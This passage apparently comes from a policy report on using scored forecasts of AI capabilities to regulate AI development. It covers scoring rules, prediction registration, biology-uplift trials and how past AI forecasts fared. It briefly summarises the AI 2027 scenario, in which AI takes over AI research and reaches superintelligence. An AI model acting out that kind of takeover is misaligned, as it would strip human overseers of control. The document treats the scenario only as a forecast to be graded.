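Bots also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, on August 20. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. But he no longer believes, as he did a year earlier, that language models cannot compete with the best human forecasters.

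The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions, so this part of Abaluck's premise looks much stronger than it did in June. But his evaluators' forecasts would all be conditional. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute told him in November that AI was probably still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

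Forecasters also struggle to predict AI progress. Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This may mean that inside information helps, as Abaluck expects. But if his evaluators underestimated progress as the superforecasters did, the trigger would fire late, which is the failure he designed it to prevent.

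A good average score is also weak evidence of accuracy in predicting rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 3% and an evaluator puts it at 1%. On average, this error worsens the evaluator's Brier score on that question by only 0.0004, the square of the 0.02 gap. The difference between the Brier scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly 40 times as large. A trigger set at 2% would not fire, even though the evaluator could still be near the top of the leaderboard.

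### Chan's test of whether developers understand their models

Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organization GovAI, proposes a much quicker way to use predictions. Companies test their models before release, but users then try many things that nobody tested. Chan wants to find out how well a developer understands what its test results imply about situations it has not tried. His main example is an imagined licensing system, in which a developer submits a model and its test results for approval:

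1. The regulator builds a new set of tests for the same category of task, perhaps with more varied inputs.
2. It puts the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run the new tests on the model.
3. It describes the tests to the developer in detail.
4. For each test, it asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands in its predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model actually does.

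A developer that gets about half the answers right has done no better than a coin toss. Its assurances about the model then deserve less trust, and the regulator can respond according to how much harm the model might do. The regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block release or further training until the developer meets certain conditions, such as predicting better on a later set of questions.

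Predicting half the results correctly is often too low a bar, however. If the model passes 90% of the new tests, a developer that predicts a pass every time will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of an independent group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. That group could also guess that a large model will pass most tests, so the developer would have to show that it knows more.

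Chan is not sure that asking for predictions is worth the trouble, because a regulator that doubts the original tests could run more of them instead. This objection is strong for quick, cheap tests and weaker for laboratory studies with human volunteers, which nobody can run dozens of times. But a developer would need years to build a track record of predicting the results of such studies.

Chan also worries that accuracy may hardly vary. If nobody can predict test results well, a poor score reveals little about a particular developer. The rules could cause this by withholding so much information that even a well-understood model becomes unpredictable. It is also unclear how to treat overestimates and underestimates. Underestimating a model is more dangerous, but penalizing it more heavily would encourage developers to overestimate every time. His possible remedies are to grade the reasoning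 as well as the answer, or to penalize developers that consistently overestimate.

Companies could try this on their own tests now, with little at stake. Unlike Abaluck's plan, it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of a disaster, and the predictions can be checked as soon as someone runs the tests. But the approach starts only when a model exists, so it gives no warning before training.

### Filing expectations before training

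Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess the risks of their models, where appropriate, "before and during training". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what they could disclose before a major training run begins. Each company would state how capable it expects the model to be and whether the model will approach any of the company's risk thresholds. It would also give the expected dates and compute, describe the training data and security measures, and name the teams that will test the model.

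Governments could use the notice to prepare their cyber defenses or public services, and outside testers could have staff ready when training ends. Some of the information would be public, but some would go only to governments because expected capabilities and release dates are useful to competitors. Belfield argues that the burden would be small, since companies planning such expensive runs already have most of this information.

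Governments can also check the filing before the outcome is known. Compute, data and the length of training should roughly fit together, and they give some idea of how capable the model will be. If a company plans a record-breaking training run but expects only a modest model, a government can ask why. A consistent filing can still be wrong, and the check works less well when much of a model's ability comes from improvements made after the main run. Once training is over, governments and the public can compare the model with the prediction, though Belfield attaches no penalty to a wrong prediction.

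*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan posted online, would base approval of new models partly on whether they behave as their developers predicted. Every company that wants to train a cutting-edge model gives the regulator a pre-registered plan describing how it expects the model to behave and what would make it stop training. On January 1, the regulator raises the limit on the size of training runs. It treats all models submitted by June 30 as if they had arrived together, then spends six months testing them. Competitors get limited access to the models to try to expose unsafe behavior. On December 31, the regulator approves the models that passed its tests and behaved as expected. If none qualifies, it postpones the next increase in the limit.

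The shared deadline is meant to remove the incentive to rush, since a company that finishes in a month gains nothing over one that takes six. The proposal also rewards companies for understanding their models, because better predictions make a model less likely to depart from its plan.

As written, however, the proposal also rewards vague predictions. It sets no standard for how precise the filing must be, and a company that predicts little is hard to prove wrong. It also doesn't specify how large a surprise must be to count, or in which direction. Under a literal reading, a model would fail to behave as expected if it were worse at coding than its developer predicted.

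The limit on size has the weaknesses of any compute threshold, and the plan lists improvements after training among its unsolved problems. One commenter expects the regulator to stop approving models altogether as they approach superintelligence, because all of them would be somewhat dangerous. The plan addresses this concern by exempting models that are two or three generations old, so a company faces at worst a delay. But if the regulator approved nothing, the delay would be indefinite, because no new generation would arrive to make the older models exempt.

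*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that AI developers publish and justify the assumptions they make about future models, and that outside experts review them. Companies that use test results to argue that their models are safe also assume, for example, that a milder warning sign will appear well before a dangerous capability and that their forecasts are accurate enough to act on. Under the proposal, high-risk development should stop if the justification is inadequate.

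They wrote in 2024 that forecasts of this kind had no track record, and that dangerous models might arrive before there had been enough generations of models to build one. They also thought that several assumptions could not yet be justified. Applied strictly, their rule would therefore have halted high-risk development immediately. Unlike Abaluck's pause, which begins when a forecast shows too much danger, theirs can begin because nobody has a forecast good enough to rule the danger out.

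The designs differ most in who makes the prediction and in what a bad result leads to:

| Proposal | Who predicts what | Information used | Who checks it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abaluck | AI evaluators: probability of disasters within 1 to 12 months | Company code, training runs and research notes | Regulator, against superforecasters and markets | Pause until the forecast falls |
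| Chan | Developer: results on new tests | Earlier tests and a description of the new ones | Regulator, against actual results | More tests, monitoring or a block |
| Belfield | Developer: capability level before training | Its own plans | Governments and the public | Questions and preparation |
| *Rolling Thresholds* | Developer: model behavior before training | Its own plans | Regulator, after six months of tests | Approval or delay |
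| Barnett and Thiergart | Developer: future capabilities, with assumptions justified | Tests of existing models | Outside experts | Halt if the justification fails |

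## Writing, registering and scoring a capability prediction

All of these designs need predictions that someone can later judge. "Models will soon help novices make pathogens" is too vague for that. It has no date and doesn't specify which models, which novices or how much help would count. Two studies published in February 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether AI helps novices in biology because they used different tests.

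*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Its 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned them to use the internet with or without AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

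The laboratory trial alone could support either answer. Active Site had registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome in advance. A forecaster who had predicted only that AI would "help" could instead point to the cell-growing results among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 79.7% of those with AI grew human cells to the required standard, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

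### Turning the claim into a question

Abaluck's template for a forecast has five parts. The table shows them for his own example, a forecast of a disaster, and for the claim about novices, with a repeat of Active Site's trial as the test.

| Part | Abaluck's disaster forecast | A capability prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI releases GPT-7 through its general API before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI puts a new model on general sale in the first half of 2027 |
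| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | At least 25% of novices with AI complete all three core tasks, and significantly fewer do so without AI |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 | Results by December 31, 2027 |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world | Adults with minimal laboratory experience |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially | Only access to AI differs between the randomly assigned groups |

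Forecasters have already linked the 25% figure to danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked superforecasters and experts to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used a different set of capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median expert expected the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI had these capabilities.

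Comparing conditional forecasts can mislead a regulator, because the condition may itself be evidence about the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. A forecaster may believe that mandates save lives and still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, OpenAI might leave out the safeguards only if its tests had shown GPT-7 to be harmless. The forecast of harm without safeguards would then be low, and a regulator could wrongly conclude that safeguards make no difference. Karger and colleagues would ask forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same. This isolates the effect of the policy, but the answer can't be scored because nobody can observe both outcomes.

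GPT-7's causal role in the disaster forecast is also hard to judge, because someone must decide whether the attackers could have succeeded without it. In a trial, the control group shows what people can do without AI, so the capability prediction is much easier to resolve. But the prediction needs some details that the five parts do not cover.

A prediction needs to specify the exact version of the test. For growing cells, Active Site required three consecutive rounds of cultivation with more than 85% of the cells alive. It also set an easier milestone of one round with more than 70% alive. If a later trial used the milestone as its pass mark, the success rate would go up even if AI had not improved.

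The prediction must also specify the tools. Participants in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, but they could not use other companies' models or ask another person for help. A new trial should cap the computing each participant can use, because many models do better when they work on an answer for longer. The prediction should also state whether the model works alone or with a novice, because models working alone in Zhang's study often did better than the novices using them.

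The prediction should name who will run the test. The judges should be blinded to which participants had AI, as they were in Active Site's trial.

Finally, the prediction needs a fallback in case nobody runs the test or its owner withdraws it. A good fallback names a second test and, if that isn't available either, a panel that will decide from whatever evidence exists by the deadline. Cancelling the prediction would be simpler, but it would let anyone who controls the test avoid a bad score by never running it.

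### Registering the prediction

Once the wording is final, the forecaster deposits the prediction with someone else. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of registration in research, describes the standard form as a permanent, time-stamped document that the public can read.

A company that doesn't want to publish what it expects of an unreleased model can give the prediction to a regulator under seal, as Abaluck proposes for his evaluators' explanations. Or it can publish a cryptographic hash of the prediction, a short string of characters that a program computes from the text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but changing even one character of the text changes the hash. When the company later releases the prediction, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the original. The text should also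 include a long random string. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording could compute the hash for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

A hash proves that a document existed, but it doesn't force a company to release it. Suppose a company predicts the answers to four yes-or-no questions, which have 16 possible sets of answers. If it publishes a hash for each set and later opens only the correct one, it will seem to have predicted all four answers correctly. A regulator can prevent this by keeping a numbered list of every deposit and opening all of them. The regulator should also choose the questions. If a forecaster skips one, the regulator can enter a default forecast and score that.

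Registration rules can fail when they depend on the people being judged, as medical research shows. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first participant. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that had not met this requirement when they were submitted to the journal. Of these, 146 had been registered late, with a median delay of 193 days, and 23 had not been registered at all. In total, 88% of the trials were published, mostly in other journals and often in ones that claimed to follow the same requirement. When the submission form asked researchers who had registered late whether they had registered in advance, 72 answered, and 60 of them incorrectly said yes.

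Researchers also change what they set out to measure. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined trials completed at German university medical centers. In a random sample of 292, the main outcome changed at some point in 55%, and in 23% the change was major, such as dropping an outcome or adding a new one. In 14% of the trials, the outcome had changed but the publication matched the latest registry entry, so readers could find the change only by checking older entries. Two of the 161 publications from trials with changes disclosed them.

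*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that 130 of 389 trials had changed their primary outcome. On average, those trials reported effects 16% larger than the others. This is consistent with researchers switching to outcomes that made their treatments look better, though the study could not establish why they switched.

Even the dates in a registry entry can change. According to *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, 235 of 11,908 trials were registered after they had started, but their entries later showed a start date that made the registration look timely. In about two-thirds of these cases, someone changed the date after the trial had finished.

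Given this evidence, a registry for capability predictions should set the time stamp itself, keep every version and show readers the first one. Some changes will be legitimate, because testers replace benchmarks that contain errors. The forecaster can then file a dated amendment before the result is known, and the regulator can score the prediction under both versions. Someone also has to compare the versions. In an experiment described in the 2023 review, sending peer reviewers information about a study's registration did not reduce discrepancies.

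### Scores that reward honesty

Take the Brier score on a single yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². Since lower is better, the forecaster wants to minimize the average:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. But (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.22 for 40% and 0.30 for 60%.

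Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Many reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. Suppose a regulator penalized forecasters by the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%. The forecaster would do best to report no risk, and a trigger set at 30% would never fire. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule then used on Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and related platforms was not proper either.

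The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Expressed as a penalty, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the penalty is 4.6, using natural logarithms. After a forecast of 0.1%, it is 6.9. The Brier scores for these two forecasts are almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.998.

This makes the logarithmic score more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. If the true chance of a disaster is 3%, a forecast of 1% raises the expected Brier score by about 1.4% and the expected logarithmic penalty by about 10%. But a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so a single careless answer can ruin a long record. A regulator could avoid this by rejecting forecasts below, say, 0.1%.

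A good score requires calibration, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, and forecasts that distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if six of 20 AI milestones arrive on time, a forecaster who gave each one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster gives an 80% chance to five of the milestones, of which four arrive, and about 13% to the other 15, of which two arrive. This forecaster is also calibrated but has a better score, 0.127.

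The 30% forecaster can serve as a baseline. A forecaster's skill is the percentage by which their score is lower than the baseline's, which here is 1 − 0.127/0.21, or about 40%. For AI, a useful baseline might assume that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. Both can be hard to beat. In the tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did not outperform either one.

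Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill measures are generally not proper, even when they are built on a proper score. If the underlying score is the Brier score, the gain from shading a forecast becomes negligible as the number of questions grows. A regulator can avoid the problem by basing any reward on the Brier score itself and publishing the skill figure alongside it. All forecasters should also answer the same questions, since a good score on easy questions is weak evidence of skill.

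### Scoring ranges and dates

Some predictions are ranges. For example, a company that enters 6, 14 and 30 months in METR's template has given an 80% range of 6 to 30 months for reaching the next capability tier. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score, where lower is better, is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the range.

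If the model reaches the tier in month 20, the score is 24, the width of the range. If it takes until month 33, the score is 24 + 10 × 3, or 54. A more confident company that predicted 12 to 16 months would score only 4 if the model reached the tier in month 14, but 44 if it did so in month 20. A vague answer such as "between 2026 and 2030" would always be penalized for its width, which is not the case under the EU's Code of Practice.

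A company can also give a probability for every possible date. This gives an answer to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model will reach the tier by month 1, by month 2 and so on. The continuous ranked probability score combines the Brier scores for these answers, and it gives partial credit for near misses.

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change which forecasts score best. Gneiting and Raftery compared rules on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five computer simulations, and the actual errors were about 1.55 times the spread of the simulations. Four proper rules gave the best scores to forecasts with 1.6 to 2.4 times that spread. Two improper rules gave the best scores to forecasts with only 0.05 and 0.02 times that spread, so forecasters scored by them would have done best by claiming to be nearly certain when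 they were not.

### How many questions make a track record

Even with a good scoring rule, a short record mostly reflects luck. Suppose the true chance is 30% on every question, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 40%. The second scores better by 0.13 when the event happens, and the first scores better by 0.07 when it doesn't. Over many questions, the first leads by an average of 0.01 per question.

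On a single question, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.092, about nine times the average lead of 0.01. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.092/√n. The lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 336 questions.

The same calculation gives a general formula. If the true chance is q, one forecaster states it exactly and the other is off by d, the number of questions needed is:

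n = 16q(1 − q)/d²

| True chance | Mistaken forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 336 |
| 30% | 60% | 37 |
| 3% | 1% | 1,164 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. With 336 questions, the better forecaster's lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Reaching that threshold four times in five takes about twice as many questions. For the rare disaster, using the logarithmic score only reduces the number of questions needed from 1,164 to about 840.

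A track record can therefore show that a forecaster is badly wrong much sooner than it can show which of two good forecasters is slightly better. This is a problem for a forecast trigger, because a ten-point difference between forecasts can decide whether the rule takes effect.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and AI questions usually are not. A new training method can raise a model's scores in coding, mathematics and biology at once, so a forecaster who did not expect the method will underestimate all three. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasters underestimated AI on all four benchmark questions. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than four independent errors would be, because the same advances in language models probably caused several of these errors.

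Suppose a company releases four models a year and predicts ten test results for each. If the score differences on any two tests of the same model have a correlation of 0.5, ten predictions carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. The company's 40 predictions a year are therefore equivalent to about seven independent ones. At that rate, distinguishing a forecaster who says 30% from one who says 60% would take five years, and distinguishing 30% from 40% would take 46. The real correlation could be higher or lower than 0.5. The calculation also treats the four models as independent of each other, which is optimistic when they come from one company.

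Abaluck allows for this kind of clustering when he compares AI forecasters. He uses a two-level bootstrap, which draws rounds of questions at random, with repeats, and then draws questions at random within each round. Repeating this many times shows how much the results depend on which rounds were in the data. A regulator could draw models first and then tests, which would give a more realistic margin of error, though a rough one if there were only a few models.

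The regulator can build a record faster by asking about several companies and different kinds of ability. It can also ask forecasters to predict the test score, with a range, instead of whether the model will pass. The answer to a yes-or-no question is the same whether the model fails narrowly or completely, but a range can show which result the forecaster expected.

### Questions that resolve too late to score

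Some of the most important predictions resolve too late for forecasters to build a track record on them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, but only 38 had resolved when it assessed the forecasts' accuracy. The next large group resolves in 2030. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters gave no clear guidance on whether to expect a catastrophe by 2100.

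Karger and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring for questions like these. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other team to try to answer the question correctly, the best strategy is to do the same.

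That strategy depends on effort. In one of their examples, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these agreements is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The answer of 500 million becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one person will always do the modeling.

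Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases, all of which resolved within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for good Brier scores, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring. The test shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people on short-term questions, but it is unknown whether it works as well on questions about the distant future.

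In a second study, two teams of proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, but their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by late September. In a later survey, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although they put the average difference at only 15%.

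Shared errors are especially concerning for AI, where forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who expects faster progress than everyone else would lose money by saying so, at least until the others changed their minds.

The method also discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure news article, but not when it is the test results of an unreleased model, which outsiders have no chance of finding. An employee who knew those results would score better by ignoring them.

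Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to outside panels than to AI companies. Even for panels, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and they say the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. A panel can still register its long-term forecasts in the usual way, so that someone can score them once the outcomes are known.

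## How accurate scored forecasts of AI progress have been

Enough predictions about AI have resolved to assess the accuracy of the kinds of people a regulator might put on a panel. Most underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. People who already expected fast progress were more accurate, though some overestimated it. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated what AI would change outside the tests.

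### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

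Four of the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 concerned AI test results. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
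| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a regulator had tied a rule to each of these results and set the trigger at 30%, as in version 3, the superforecasters' forecasts would have set off none of the four rules, and the experts' only the one for QuALITY.

The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters', but this does not show that the experts understood AI better. Experts may simply tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, and the optimists happened to be closer on AI. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines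 that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when experts had predicted 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

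Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. But the median did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat one that assumed no change. These algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so if nearly everyone on a panel underestimates progress, the median forecast will underestimate it too.

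The questions that resolve in 2030 will test the same disagreement over a longer period. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. It received answers from 421 people, most of whom it reached through X and its newsletter. The research group Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the 73% with professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less.

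Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
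| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of the starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while the survey was open. About a third of the forecasters answered before the announcement and worked from lower starting scores.

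Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts mostly good. This is slightly generous, because Epoch AI wrote its assessment before correcting the OSWorld result, which it had first recorded as 66.3%. Compared with the corrected figure, the forecast was about 13 percentage points too low. The close match on RE-Bench also depends on a single model, which attempted only five of the seven problems.

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 points. Epoch AI looked at the reasons a few dozen forecasters gave and suspects two mistakes. Some forecasters said the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate the trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Those forecasters were partly predicting what companies would publish, rather than what the models could do. A regulator that relied on published scores would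 have to ask forecasters which of these they were predicting.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies trained their models specifically to do well on it and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and is not sure why the best score stopped near 81%. In its own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, but no single model could solve all of those.

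People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Their predictions were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The survey also covered OpenAI's risk ratings. Under its 2023 policy, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in several areas. The median forecaster gave these probabilities for 2025:

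- 60% that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium
- 65% that the rating for autonomy would rise from low to medium
- 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high

All three ratings rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. The average Brier score for the other three is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone by.

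The forecast about weapons would still have worked as a trigger. It was exactly 30%, so a rule with the threshold in version 3 would have taken effect before OpenAI raised the rating. A forecast can give useful warning of an event even if it puts the chance below 50%. But the rating is imperfect evidence of danger, because OpenAI raised it while unsure whether its models had reached the capability threshold.

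Forecasters did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew by a factor of about 4.8, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

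### *AI 2027*, graded by the people who wrote it

The nonprofit AI Futures Project helped design the survey, and some of its staff took part. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members who gave their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The project is better known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027. The scenario includes many figures that readers can check.

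In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each quantity's rate of change with the rate in the scenario, and found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change the scenario expected to take 12 months would take about 18.

The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s individual predictions varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

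The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s forecast for METR's time horizons depends on which prediction is scored. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph published with *AI 2027* showed, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model.

The group graded its own work, which is a weakness, but it did not choose the most flattering method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first to keep those seven from dominating the score. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%.

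Later evidence has been more favorable to the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised its estimate of AI progress to 70–90% of the predicted pace. Todd notes that *AI 2027* predicted the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

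In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario. Their calculation covers one company and one measure, and is subject to the wide uncertainty in METR's estimate.

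The scenario gives a single path without probabilities, so none of these grades is a probabilistic score like the Brier score. Todd points out that the scenario showed the path its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. Progress could therefore be slower than in the scenario without contradicting their beliefs.

Their forecasts have also moved back and forth. The group moved its expected dates later during 2025. In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029. By August it was November 2027, assuming companies went as fast as they technically could. In November, all the forecasters in the group predicted that an AI better than a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. A rule tied to forecasts like these could take effect, lapse and take effect again within two years.

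### A standing panel of experts

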